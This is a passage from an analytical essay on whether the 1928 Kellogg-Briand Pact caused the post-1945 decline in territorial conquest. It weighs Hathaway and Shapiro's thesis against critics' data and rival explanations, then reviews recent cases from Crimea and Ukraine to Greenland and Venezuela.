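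But Mulder chose a period that begins just after a war, and because wars cluster, a long record will contain quiet stretches. Hathaway and Shapiro themselves describe a slowdown in the 1850s and 1860s, before the great colonial seizures. The quiet of the 1920s also ended when Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Mulder's figures show that the last years before the pact were already unusually peaceful by this measure, but not that conquest would have stayed rare without the pact.

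Other researchers also put the turning point at 1945 or later. According to the American Journal of International Law's review, Gary Goertz, Paul Diehl and Alexandru Balas wrote in *The Puzzle of Peace* (2016) that conquest "becomes extremely rare" after the Second World War. Hathaway and Shapiro cite the book as consistent with their conclusions. The two books are not fully independent evidence, because Goertz and Diehl helped create the Correlates of War list of territorial changes. The findings of both books fit a break in the 1940s better than one in 1928.

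In a 2017 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Ardeshir Pezeshk summarised two further objections to the 1928 date. Fazal, who studied the disappearance of whole states, thought 1945 was a better starting point. The political scientist Mark Zacher held that states began to accept the norm of territorial integrity when they adopted Article 2(4) of the UN Charter that year. He defined the norm as a rule against using force to change the borders between states. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), he counted forty attempts to take territory by force after the Second World War, few of which succeeded.

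### Did conquerors keep what they took after 1928?

To support their account of the middle period, Hathaway and Shapiro also claim that states treated most conquests after 1928 as illegal and reversed nearly all of them after the Second World War. The dates would then matter less, because the conquests of the 1930s and early 1940s did not last. The claim holds for conquests by Germany, Italy and Japan. Ethiopia, Czechoslovakia and Norway regained their independence, and China regained Manchuria.

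The Soviet Union was an exception, because it kept most of the land it took in 1939 and 1940, including most of eastern Poland, Karelia and other Finnish territory, the Baltic states until 1991, and Bessarabia and northern Bukovina from Romania. Together these areas cover more than 400,000 square kilometres, about as much as all states would conquer in 27 years at the later average rate.

The reply to the reviewers mentions some of this, saying that the war moved Europe's borders "only slightly", mainly between the Soviet Union on one side and Poland and Germany on the other. "Slightly" is a poor description of what happened to Poland, which lost nearly half of its pre-war territory in the east and received German land in the west as compensation. Germany lost about a quarter of its 1937 territory.

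The Soviet gains also became legally more secure. Poland signed a border treaty with Moscow in August 1945, and Finland confirmed its losses in the peace treaty of 1947. Other governments accepted both borders, but the United States never accepted the annexation of the Baltic states. These cases cannot be divided simply into conquests that states reversed and conquests they refused to recognise.

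Whether a conquest lasted depended mostly on who won the war. The defeated powers gave up their gains, while the Soviet Union, on the winning side, kept most of its own. History News Network makes a similar point, that the land came back only because "the most terrible war in history compelled its return". So "nearly all" is too strong, but most of the territory that states conquered in those years went back, because the Axis powers had overrun far more land than the Soviet Union kept.

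Mulder describes one of Hathaway and Shapiro's charts as a count of "internationally accepted" conquests, which was very high before 1929, lower until 1948 and close to zero afterwards. That count would fall if governments stopped recognising seizures, even if states seized as much land as before. It may be a fair test of whether conquests "stick", the word *Outlawing war, it actually worked* uses for a conqueror's chance of keeping what it takes, but it cannot show that fewer states tried. Hathaway and Shapiro's yearly rates, 1.21 and 0.26, are better evidence that seizures became rarer, because their description of these rates does not limit them to accepted conquests.

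### Failed attempts and small seizures

A list of territorial transfers also leaves out failed attempts at conquest. North Korea's attempt to take the South in 1950 adds little or nothing to it, although the attempt started a war that killed millions. According to Pezeshk, Dan Altman, a political scientist who studies territorial disputes, raised this objection when the New York Times article came out. If states kept attacking their neighbours as often but lost more of the time, the number of transfers would fall without any decline in attempts.

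Suppose states made ten attempts at conquest per decade in both periods, but eight succeeded in the first and two in the second. A list of territorial transfers would show a 75 per cent decline in conquest, even though states attacked just as often. Hathaway and Shapiro would still count the lower success rate as an achievement, because they argue that conquerors can no longer expect to keep what they take. But the number of invasions matters at least as much to the country under attack.

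Pezeshk notes that one earlier study, by Paul Hensel, Michael Allison and Ahmed Khanani, did include failed attempts at conquest and still linked a decline to territorial integrity norms. For *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman collected his own data on attempts to conquer territory, whether or not they succeeded, and separated attempts on whole states from attempts on parts of states. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts on parts of states stayed far more common than earlier researchers had thought.

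Altman also found that the method of conquest had changed. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid a war, a strategy he calls the fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the owner is less likely to fight back. Seizures of such small territories have not declined.

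The strategy is a gamble on how much loss the other side will accept. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* gives Altman's example of Argentina, which wrongly expected Britain to accept its seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. But most land grabs do not start wars. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that neither the value of the land nor the ethnicity of its inhabitants can explain most of the seizures since 1945. They suggest that many began with people who wanted to be seen seizing territory, including officers seeking advancement.

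Altman has since extended the data. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), his book *Taking Territory* uses 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, or about 1.6 a year. That is six times Hathaway and Shapiro's rate of 0.26 for the years after 1948, but the two figures measure different things because Altman's includes failed attempts and very small seizures, and covers the 1930s and the Second World War as well as the quieter years since.

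Altman's data describe conquest since 1945 better than a list of transfers does, but they are less useful for judging the fall since the nineteenth century because they begin in 1918. A more thorough search would probably find more failed attempts and minor seizures before 1918 too, so adding these cases only to the later period would hide a real decline. Altman agrees with Hathaway and Shapiro about large conquests. The area that states conquered fell much further than the number of conquests, as one would expect if states had stopped taking whole countries but still took small pieces of them. The disagreement is over those small pieces. Hathaway and Shapiro's figures suggest that taking territory by force has become exceptional, while Altman's suggest that it continues on a smaller scale.

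### War or conquest?

Stephen Wertheim accepts that wars of conquest have declined, but objects that Hathaway and Shapiro "move the goalposts" by judging the pact on conquest, which it does not mention. The pact also renounced wars fought for strategic, economic and ideological reasons. Wertheim adds that Hathaway and Shapiro sometimes switch from conquest to war in general when they want to make a larger claim, although they struggle to show that warfare as a whole has declined.

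The authors reply that land used to be one of the main reasons for going to war, so refusing to recognize conquests weakens the motive for war as well as for conquest. They acknowledge that wars for other purposes continue, but note that the pact did not prohibit civil wars, which have become more common. They rely on other researchers' work to show that wars between states in general have declined, and say this work makes the decline almost conventional wisdom.

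This is a good reason to study conquest, but it does not fully answer Wertheim. The United States overthrew Iraq's government in 2003 without annexing any land, so the invasion does not count as a conquest, although it was a war between two states on a scale the pact was meant to prevent. John Mueller notes in the same exchange that American military operations this century have generally not been conquest in the usual sense, but have led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Counting conquests tests one important effect that a ban on war might have, but a government could conquer nothing and still break the pact.

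There is less agreement about whether war itself has declined. According to the Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?*, Braumoeller found "essentially no change" in the trend of the use of force over the last 200 years. He attributed the recent decline in war to smaller, weaker and more distant states having fewer opportunities to fight. The number of wars can therefore fall even if governments are as willing to fight as before, just as the risk per state can fall because there are more states.

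The older records of war are also incomplete. The economist Michael Spagat argues in the Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023) that the Correlates of War data on wars between states are unfit for judging whether war has declined. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, he says, they include only wars in which Britain or France recognised all the belligerents, which leaves out wars in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. They also begin after the Napoleonic Wars and record no war until 1823. He prefers Project Mars, a dataset by the political scientist Jason Lyall that does not depend on recognition by colonial powers. The list of territorial changes has a milder version of the same fault, since it includes a change only if at least one recognised state was involved.

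Altman's findings complicate Wertheim's objection. Altman concludes that states now avoid aggression likely to lead to war more than they avoid changing borders, and that the change in conquest is a symptom of war's decline rather than its cause. If he is right, the behavior that became rarer is closer to what the pact renounced than conquest is, and Hathaway and Shapiro would have matched the pact's text better by measuring war.

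The major powers have also not gone to war with one another since 1945, unless one counts the Korean War, in which Chinese and American armies fought each other from 1950 to 1953. Even leaving Korea aside, researchers disagree over whether some seventy years without a war on the scale of the two world wars is long enough to show a lasting change, since wars of that size were always rare.

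## Did the pact cause the decline?

Conquest became much rarer after 1948, but that alone does not show that the 1928 pact caused the decline. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the pact led the United States and the League to refuse to recognise conquests. In their account, this refusal shaped the Allies' aims in the Second World War, and the Allies wrote those aims into the UN Charter, which left states with less to gain by taking land.

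The whole chain is less certain than any one of its four links. If each link had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right would be 41 per cent. Stephen Wertheim argues in Jackson and colleagues that such a long chain also makes it hard to single out the treaty at its start.

### What supports each link

The first link, from the pact to non-recognition, has the best evidence, because both Stimson and the League Assembly named the pact when they refused recognition. The signatories had mixed motives. In *The Internationalists and Their Plan to Outlaw War* (London Review of Books), the historian Isabel Hull explains that Germany, with its army capped at 100,000 men, gained relative power from any limit on war, while Japan thought it was making a diplomatic gesture. According to Hull, Hathaway and Shapiro argue that these motives did not matter once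 the pact was law. They seem right, since Stimson could hold Japan to its signature whatever Japan had meant by it.

The main evidence that non-recognition shaped the Allies' war aims is that the Atlantic Charter resembles the Stimson doctrine. Hathaway and Shapiro read the Charter's renunciation of territorial gains as a restatement of the doctrine. But Wertheim notes that by the end of the First World War, a decade before the pact, the Allies had also pledged not to annex new territory, so Roosevelt and Churchill had an older model.

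Hathaway and Shapiro (2017) also write, in *The Internationalists vs. the Realists and Neocons*, that the borders of 1928 determined which state got back land lost to conquest. This would be strong evidence for the pact if the Allies had used 1928 as the dividing line, but their treatment of Japan suggests they did not. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the United States, Britain and China announced that Japan would lose Taiwan, taken in 1895, and Korea, annexed in 1910. Germany also lost eastern land it had held in 1928.

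Historians dispute how far the pact influenced the UN Charter. In the same article, Hathaway and Shapiro write that James Shotwell began his early draft of the Charter with language copied from the pact. This shows that Shotwell had the pact in mind, but it is weaker evidence that the pact influenced the governments that negotiated the final text.

The last link, from the Charter to fewer conquests, is the least documented. The timing fits, and outcasting could explain how the ban made conquest less profitable, but there is much less evidence that governments held back for this reason.

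### The twenty-year delay

Wertheim asks why a treaty signed in 1928 would have begun to stop conquest only two decades later. Hathaway and Shapiro answer by comparing the pact to the American Declaration of Independence, which was fulfilled only after a war, a failed first constitution and a second one in 1789. They argue that the pact likewise needed a world war, the collapse of the League of Nations and the founding of the UN.

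The comparison shows that a delay is possible. But a delay also leaves time for other causes, and those twenty years included the most destructive war in history, the invention of nuclear weapons and the rise of American power. Glennon thinks the authors should have taken the delay as a warning about such causes. He suggests that a strict legalist could just as well choose the UN Charter of 1945 as the turning point.

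Outcasting explains the delay better. In the earlier worked example, conquest stopped being profitable only at the seventh refusal. If real conquests are similar, a ban could have almost no effect for years and then a large one once enough big economies enforced it.

This doesn't explain why enough states acted together after 1945 when they had not in 1932, even though the League's members had agreed to non-recognition on paper. The most obvious difference is that the Axis powers had lost a war and the United States had joined the United Nations. The pact could therefore have mattered despite the delay, but only if the Second World War mattered at least as much.

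### What the rival causes predict

Other proposed causes can be compared with the pact by asking when and where each would have made conquest rarer.

| Proposed cause | When conquest should have fallen | Where it should have fallen most |
|---|---|---|
| Revulsion after the First World War | From about 1919 | Countries that had lost many soldiers |
| The League of Nations | From 1920, until members stopped supporting it | Among League members |
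| The Second World War | From 1945 | Countries that had fought in it |
| Nuclear weapons | From 1945, and more so after the Soviet test of 1949 | Between nuclear powers and their allies |
| American power | From about 1945 | Countries the United States protected |
| Trade | Whenever trade was high | Between close trading partners |
| States' firmer hold on their own territory | Gradually, over many decades | Among the best-governed states |

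**Revulsion after the First World War.** John Mueller thinks attitudes had changed before anyone drafted the pact. Before 1914 many European and American writers praised war as noble or cleansing and called peace corrupting, but after 1918 few did. Even Hitler professed to hate war in his foreign policy speeches of the 1930s. Mueller's explanation fits the quiet years from 1921 to 1928, which the pact cannot explain because it did not yet exist. It also fits Japan's early return to conquest, since Japan had lost few soldiers in the war. But Italy had lost hundreds of thousands and still invaded Ethiopia. Mueller also blames the Second World War in Europe almost entirely on Hitler, which understates the parts that Mussolini and Stalin played. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that attitudes changed, but think that changing the rules between states required a change in the law. Neither revulsion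 nor the pact stopped the conquests of the 1930s, which is a difficulty for both views.

Wertheim gives the League of Nations more credit than the pact, arguing that the law on war and conquest changed far more between 1914 and 1919 than in the five years before or after the pact. In 1914 President Woodrow Wilson declared strict neutrality, and by 1919 the victors were creating a body to prohibit and punish future wars. Nicholas Mulder, in Humanity, thinks the League has at least as good a claim as the pact to have ended recognised wars of conquest. The timing fits, since the 1920s were quiet and conquest returned once the League's leading members would not act. But the League dissolved in 1946, so it could have caused the later decline only through its influence on the UN, after an even longer delay than the pact's. The League and the pact also had most of the same members, which makes their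 effects hard to separate.

The Second World War is the cause that best fits the timing of the decline. Daniel Gorman argues that the war had to destroy the old order before the pact's ideas could take root. Peter Jackson points out that exceptionally destructive wars had also made new peace arrangements possible in 1815 and 1918.

The years after 1815 are a useful comparison because war was still legal. Glennon notes that apart from the Crimean War, no war between 1815 and 1914 involved more than two great powers. But European states kept conquering Africa and Asia, whereas after 1945 conquest became rare nearly everywhere. Exhaustion after a terrible war could explain why the great powers stopped fighting one another, but not why they stopped taking land from weaker peoples. A general ban could explain that, and so could the end of the European empires, which left fewer peoples without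 a state of their own.

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that nuclear weapons could not have influenced the change in legal rules, which began in 1932 and was complete by 1945. They say the same of NATO, the American-led alliance founded in 1949. They are right about the rules, but conquest itself did not become rare until after 1948, so the timing of its decline fits nuclear weapons and NATO at least as well as it fits the pact.

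They also ask why the United States did not conquer more land while it was the only nuclear power, given that it had taken much of its Southwest from Mexico a century earlier. This is a good question because it shows that power does not determine what a state wants. They answer that the United States had been committed to outlawing war since 1928. But Mulder observes that the country had turned from annexation to informal domination in the first two decades of the twentieth century, before the pact.

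The nuclear explanation fits less well with where conquest declined. Conquest has also been rare between African states, most of which had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally bound to defend them. In 1964 African governments promised to respect the borders they had inherited at independence. That shared rule explains their conduct better than nuclear deterrence does, though it was not the pact's own rule.

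**American power.** Max Boot, reviewing Hathaway and Shapiro's book, credited the decline to American alliances such as NATO. Joel Rosenthal's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* (Carnegie Council, 2018) takes a middle position. It accepts that the norms changed but says they achieve little without force behind them. Reversing Iraq's annexation of Kuwait took an American-led army as well as non-recognition, which supports his view. Mueller thinks American protection was hardly needed, because the Soviet Union favoured subversion and revolution and had no interest in Hitler's kind of conquest. Hathaway and Shapiro partly agree with Boot, writing that the system depends on the United States staying willing to maintain it. But they reject the choice between law and power, because a conqueror gains little if others do not accept the result.

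Trade could discourage conquest, because a state that attacks its suppliers and customers harms itself. Mulder argues that the wave of conquest in the 1930s followed the collapse of world trade. But by his figures, trade reached a third of world output in 1917 and did not exceed that share until 1972, more than twenty years after conquest had become rare. Hathaway and Shapiro argue the reverse, that the end of conquest made trade safer. This also fits the record poorly, because world trade grew enormously between the 1850s and 1914, when conquest was still legal. Trade probably affected how attractive conquest was at times, but it does not explain the drop in conquest after 1948.

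One explanation for the decline in conquest, which Gorman draws from the historian Charles Maier, is that states became better at governing their own land and so had less reason to take their neighbours'. This fits a slow decline over many decades, but it doesn't fit Germany and Japan, which were among the best-administered states in the world when they set out to conquer their neighbours. Glennon suggests a related cause that avoids this problem. More land may have been open to conquest before the 1920s because fewer peoples had the weapons, money and allies to defend it. That could explain much of the fall in colonial conquest, but not the conquests of the 1930s.

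Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, adds the spread of democracy and the growing difficulty of ruling a hostile population. Glennon counts fewer than twenty democracies in 1928 and at least a hundred in 2017, but much of that growth came after the 1970s, too late to explain the drop. The difficulty of ruling hostile populations fits the evidence better. Altman finds that states still seize small, thinly populated places but rarely attempt whole countries, as one would expect if popular resistance were the main obstacle. The legal ban alone does not explain this pattern, because it covers empty islands as much as crowded provinces. But foreign governments are also less likely to give up trade over an empty island, so the pattern does not rule out outcasting.

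### Would the world have turned out the same without the pact?

Mueller reads *The Internationalists* as one large counterfactual claim that war between states would still be routine if nobody had signed the pact. He proposes instead that the world would have turned out "pretty much the same" without it. He accepts that the pact contributed to the decline at various points, but doubts that it was necessary.

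Hathaway and Shapiro first reply that nobody can rerun history to find out whether the pact caused the decline. This is true, but it applies equally to every rival cause. They then argue that something can be a cause of an outcome that would have happened without it. If two independent fires burn down a house, each helps explain the destruction, even though either would have been enough.

The principle is sound, but the example does not suit the pact. Either fire could have destroyed the house alone, while Hathaway and Shapiro say in the same reply that the pact could not work by itself. A closer comparison is three people pushing a stalled car that any two of them could move but none could move alone. All three help to move it, even though any one of them could be spared. The pact could have been a cause in this sense, alongside the Second World War and American power. It would then deserve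 only a share of the credit, and its defenders would still have to show that it contributed to the decline.

Hathaway and Shapiro also reject the counterfactual that Mueller attributes to them. They compare it to claiming that people would still be sitting in the dark if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, and they think it highly likely that states would have restricted war by law at some later time. This is a large concession. If the victors of the Second World War would have banned force in 1945 even without the pact, then the pact brought the ban forward by seventeen years, during which conquest declined only slightly. In that case, the pact could have affected the later decline only by making the Charter's ban stronger or more widely accepted. That is plausible, because governments had been citing the pact against one another since 1929, but Hathaway and Shapiro mostly argue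 that the pact made the rules change sooner.

They also reply that the pact was indispensable, at least in the short term, because Stimson gave it as his reason for refusing to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria, and nothing else seemed to have changed between 1928 and 1932. But Stimson also had Bryan's precedent of 1915 and the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, in which Japan, the United States and seven other states had promised to respect China's sovereignty and territorial integrity. He relied heavily on the treaty in his open letter to Borah. Without the pact, he could probably still have refused recognition, though not as a rule for the whole world.

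Hathaway and Shapiro argue against Gorman that lower profits from conquest might explain why it became rare, but not why governments now condemn it as illegal. They point out that when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions and called the annexation illegal, rather than wondering why Russia had made such an irrational choice.

That is a good argument about the law, but Gorman was explaining the decline in conquest, and whatever caused the decline need not also explain the law. The law and the decline may also share a cause. Governments find it easier to ban what they no longer want to do, and Mulder argues that the leading powers agreed to the pact because the world order of 1928 already suited them. Glennon likewise objects that whatever led states to ratify the pact could also have led them to comply with it. The reaction to Crimea is better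 evidence that the ban has consequences than that the pact created the ban, since the UN Charter alone would have justified the sanctions.

### Walt's demand

In a Foreign Policy article of 29 September 2017, *There's Still No Reason to Think the Kellogg-Briand Pact Accomplished Anything*, Walt argued that if changing norms had caused the decline, there should be numerous cases of leaders who had a clear incentive to expand their territory but chose not to because they thought doing so was inherently wrong. He found no such cases in the book, and Wertheim agrees that it offers none.

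Hathaway and Shapiro replied in the same magazine on 9 October with *What Realists Don't Understand About Law*. According to Wertheim's summary, they argued that law shapes how states define their interests. A government that knows others will reject its conquest may never want one, so historians may find no moment when it was tempted. *Philosophy of Law and the Decline of War* (Cotton 2017) reports their main example, the United States' invasion of Mexico in 1846 over unpaid debts. They doubt that it would have happened if the law had forbidden it, because buyers would have paid less for resources without legal title.

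Cotton, a philosopher, finds Walt's test unfair. One could equally ask Walt to name leaders who thought a war obligatory and gave it up because of the cost. Cotton also points out that a leader who obeyed the law against every incentive would be evidence for a different theory, since Hathaway and Shapiro claim that law works mostly by changing incentives. He thinks a ban could change incentives even without a world government, by helping states coordinate a boycott.

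This answers the test as Walt worded it, but Mexico is a weak example. The United States settled California and the Southwest with its own citizens and could have sold California's gold abroad regardless of who had the better title to the mines. Foreign governments could therefore have denied it only a small part of the land's value.

A narrower version of Walt's demand is also still reasonable. If leaders avoid conquest because others will not recognise it, some of them should have mentioned this in private when they weighed the consequences. A small test of this kind, published in Just Security, used the secret diary of Kido Koichi, later Emperor Hirohito's closest adviser. During the Manchurian crisis, Kido worried about coup attempts, an army out of control and punishment by the League. He took some notice of Stimson's refusal to accept changes made by force, but he never mentioned the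 pact or a norm against aggression.

The article calls this only a quick check, and Japan is not the best test case because it went ahead with the conquest. Kido's interest in Stimson's statement is also slight evidence that the pact reached him indirectly. A better test would be the private papers of governments that considered a conquest after 1945 and decided against it. Before the book came out, Ardeshir Pezeshk similarly said in Duck of Minerva that he would look for debates among policymakers about the purpose of war.

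In Lawfare's *Laws of War*, the political scientist Ian Hurd argues that both liberals and realists look for signs that law constrains governments and overlook how it also enables them. A ban on aggression, for instance, makes it easier for a government to win support for a war it can present as self-defence. Cases of restraint would therefore show only part of the ban's effect.

### The strong thesis and the weak one

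Part of this dispute comes from confusing two claims. The stronger claim is that the pact remade the world, as the book's subtitle says. Seva Gunitsky, in War on the Rocks, takes the book to mean that the pact was the main cause of peace between the great powers since 1945. The weaker claim is that the pact was one of several causes that made conquest rarer.

Most critics accept the weak thesis or something close to it. Gorman calls the pact a significant part of wider efforts at cooperation between the wars. Mueller finds it plausible that the pact helped, and Glennon has no doubt that it had some effect but asks how much. Rosenthal is less sure that the change in norms affected what governments did. Wertheim denies that the pact was central or even necessary to the change in the laws of war, and thinks its only direct effect may have been to encourage Axis conquest. Walt's title rejects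 even the weak thesis.

Hathaway and Shapiro differ across their writings on how much the pact mattered. In their book, they rank it "among the most transformative events of human history". In the roundtable, they call it "merely the start of the process" and agree with Gorman that it needed the Second World War. But in their Lawfare article, they claim that every other explanation of the decline of war assumes that states had outlawed it. According to Glennon, the book traces even the calming effect of nuclear weapons to a commitment rooted in the pact. If the rival causes worked only because of the pact, evidence for any of them would also be evidence for the pact, and nothing could count against it.

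The weak thesis can be tested, and the evidence for it is stronger on the law than on how governments behaved. Stimson, Lauterpacht and the Nuremberg judges all used the pact to justify positions that would have been harder to defend without it. The evidence that the pact's legal influence later stopped governments from taking land is mostly circumstantial, and it supports the UN Charter as an explanation at least as well as the pact.

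## Is the ban on conquest still holding?

Russia and the United States can each veto Security Council action against themselves. In the main cases since 2014, one of the two broke the ban on force, threatened to break it, or accepted a friendly government's hold on land taken by force. Other governments had to decide for themselves whether to enforce the ban, much as they did over Manchuria.

### Crimea and Ukraine

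Russian troops without insignia took control of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula, in late February 2014, and Russia annexed it on 18 March after a hurried referendum. Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that called the referendum invalid. The General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states, then declared it invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Only a few governments, including those of North Korea and Nicaragua, have recognised Crimea as Russian.

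The penalties for Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 were mild. Russia lost its place in the G8, and the United States and the European Union restricted lending to Russian banks and sales of oil technology. Europe went on buying Russian gas. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2015 that sanctions and Russia's counter-sanctions initially cut Russian output by 1 to 1.5 per cent. In 2018 the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, promised never to recognise the annexation and cited Sumner Welles's 1940 declaration on the Baltic states as his model.

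Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and that September it announced the annexation of four more regions, none of which it fully held. In the General Assembly, 141 states condemned the invasion and 143 rejected the annexations, with five against and 35 abstaining each time. Hathaway (2026), in *The Great Unraveling Has Begun*, writes that the condemnation helped avert what would probably have been "a death blow to the legal order". Almost no government other than North Korea's has backed the annexations.

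This time the outcasting was much more severe. The Council of Europe expelled Russia, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. The US Treasury estimated in December 2023 that the Russian economy was more than 5 per cent smaller than had been forecast before the war. But it shrank slightly in 2022 and then grew by about 4 per cent a year in 2023 and 2024, largely because of war spending. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, note that China has long undermined sanctions by buying oil, gas and goods that other states refuse. India also weakened the boycott by buying large amounts of Russian oil.

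In November 2026 Russia still held about 19 per cent of Ukraine, including Crimea, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Ukraine : à Abou Dhabi, Washington avance un plan favorable à Poutine* (2026). The prospect of sanctions did not deter the invasion, and four years of sanctions have not made Russia withdraw. Ukraine has survived as a state mainly because its army fought and other governments armed it.

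### Who would recognise Russia's gains?

The United States has moved away from Pompeo's promise. In April 2025 its negotiators proposed legal recognition of Crimea as Russian. In November 2025 they backed a 28-point draft under which Crimea and the Donbas regions of Luhansk and Donetsk would be "recognised as de facto Russian, including by the United States", as TRT World's *Ukraine to cede Donbass region to Russia, cap troops at 600,000* reported. The draft would also have readmitted Russia to the G8 and the world economy, though sanctions would return if it invaded again.

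De facto recognition accepts that a state controls land without accepting that it owns it, which was roughly Britain's position on the Baltic annexations. But the draft peace plan blurred this distinction. Ukraine would have had to leave the part of Donetsk that Russia's army had failed to take, and The Straits Times' *How US-Russia peace plan would carve up Ukraine’s territory* explains that this area would have become a demilitarised zone internationally recognised as belonging to Russia.

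Ukraine then negotiated a 20-point version without the demand that it treat seized land as Russian. The new text made the front line the de facto line of contact, according to TRT World's *Zelenskyy reveals new 20-point US-Ukraine plan to end war with Russia*. President Volodymyr Zelensky said any withdrawal would need a referendum. The United States may still have been offering Moscow recognition of its control over the land, since Censor.NET's *US ready to recognise Russia’s control over occupied Ukrainian territories* relayed a Telegraph report that this remained part of Washington's strategy.

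The three governments met again in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. The Economist reported an American idea to redraw the internal boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk, so that Vladimir Putin could claim both regions in full while Ukraine kept the cities it still held there. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that sources in the Ukrainian delegation denied that Washington had proposed this. The talks produced an outline agreement on exchanging prisoners but no progress on territory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Abu Dhabi Talks Did—and Didn’t—Achieve* (2026) reports that Moscow still wants Ukraine to withdraw from all of the Donbas. International Business Times' *UAE Takes Key Role in Russia-Ukraine Peace Talks as US Joins Negotiations* says European countries will join the next round.

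A treaty in which Ukraine ceded the land would be a greater break with practice since 1945 than the occupation. According to an opinion piece in News Arena India, there is no evident case of one UN member ceding recognised territory to another after an invasion. The nearest exception is probably Goa, which India seized in 1961 and Portugal accepted as Indian in 1974, but Goa was a colony. A cession by Ukraine would also be legally doubtful, because the rules on coerced treaties and non-recognition would apply even if Ukraine signed. Russia's constitution has banned giving up territory since 2020, so any compromise over the annexed regions would be awkward for Putin too.

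### The Golan Heights and Western Sahara

The United States had already recognised two other territorial claims that rested on force. Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and extended its own law there in 1981. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously declared the extension void. On 25 March 2019 President Donald Trump recognised Israeli sovereignty over the Golan. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, argued that a state may keep land it takes in a defensive war, but the General Assembly's 1970 declaration makes no such exception. Few if any other governments have recognised Israel's claim.

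Morocco began moving into Western Sahara, then a Spanish colony, in 1975, shortly after the International Court of Justice found that Morocco's historical ties to the territory did not amount to sovereignty. Trump recognised Morocco's claim on 10 December 2020, when Morocco agreed to establish relations with Israel. Israel followed in 2023, and France said in 2024 that the territory's future lay under Moroccan sovereignty. In October 2025 the Security Council endorsed Morocco's autonomy plan as the basis for talks, by 11 votes to none.

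Joe Biden's administration did not reverse American recognition of Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara or Israeli sovereignty over the Golan while it was organising the sanctions on Russia. This made the American position on Ukraine harder to defend in principle. The two cases also show that American recognition does not settle the question for other states. Recognition of Morocco's claim gained support, as Western Sahara had never been an independent state and Morocco had spent decades courting other governments. Recognition of Israel's claim gained almost none, as the Golan belonged to Syria, a UN member.

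### Greenland and Venezuela

Trump's demand for Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, came closer to the old kind of conquest. In January 2026 he rejected the existing American military rights there as insufficient and said that "ownership" was necessary for psychological reasons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Illegal, Aggressive, and Unstable*. The paper also mentions reports that he had ordered invasion plans. The Latin America Working Group's *When ‘Might Makes Right’ Becomes U.S. Foreign Policy* (2026) quotes his adviser Stephen Miller, who said when discussing the island that the real world is "governed by force". On 21 January Trump said in Davos that he would not use force.

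The dispute ended, for now, with an agreement the three governments announced on 18 September. Trump claimed "permanent control" over the island's security, but the Indian Express' *Trump says US has ‘permanent control’ over Greenland security* (2026) notes that the United States already had broad military access under a 1951 treaty. The signed text, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and territorial integrity in its preamble. According to a list of terms in Drudge Retort's *US, Greenland, Denmark Sign Deal in Bid to End Arctic Standoff*, the United States may open new defence areas at two named sites, but any others would need mutual agreement. The agreement takes effect only after parliamentary procedures in Denmark and Greenland.

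No land changed hands in the Greenland dispute, so it does not count as a conquest. It may count as gunboat diplomacy, since The Free Press Journal's *Greenland, Denmark Say Proposed US Security Deal Will Not Compromise Sovereignty* (2026) says that Trump's threats pushed Denmark and Greenland into negotiations. But Denmark would struggle to prove that threats produced the final text, because Trump renounced force eight months before the signing. Denmark also presents the deal as a success.

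On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in Venezuela, seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. Hathaway reports that local authorities counted at least 80 dead. Hofer (2026), in *What Trump’s Intervention in Venezuela reveals about International Law*, says the United States aimed to change the regime and control the country's oil. Trump spoke of "running" Venezuela, but he annexed no territory and left Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, in office as acting president.

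Most international lawyers who have written about the US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro consider it illegal, including the head of Chatham House's law programme in *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Greenland Gambit Bolsters NATO Mission, Avoids Illegal War* (2026) disagrees, though it says an invasion of Greenland would have been unlawful. The raid broke the ban on force, but like the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, it did not lead to annexation, as Russia's seizure of Crimea did.

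### What would count as the death of the norm?

Hathaway and Shapiro have been warning of a collapse since early in Trump's second term. Their *Might Unmakes Right* (2025) calls the collapse "catastrophic" in its subtitle but refers to potential erosion in its abstract. A month or so later, Hathaway and Patrick described the norm against territorial conquest as "highly resilient" while warning that its success might be coming to an end. These statements are compatible if the norm was strong until recently and is now in danger, but they don't specify what evidence would show that it no longer held.

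Violations alone cannot show that the ban has failed, since people also break laws that still work. A large rise in violations would be better evidence. Hathaway calculates that battle deaths in conflicts that crossed borders averaged under 15,000 a year from 1989 to 2014 and over 100,000 a year since. The rise is alarming, but the figures include civil wars that foreign states joined as well as invasions, so they do not measure conquest. They also leave out the Cold War. The Korean War killed soldiers at a higher yearly rate than the post-2014 average, at a time when, by her account, the ban was beginning to work.

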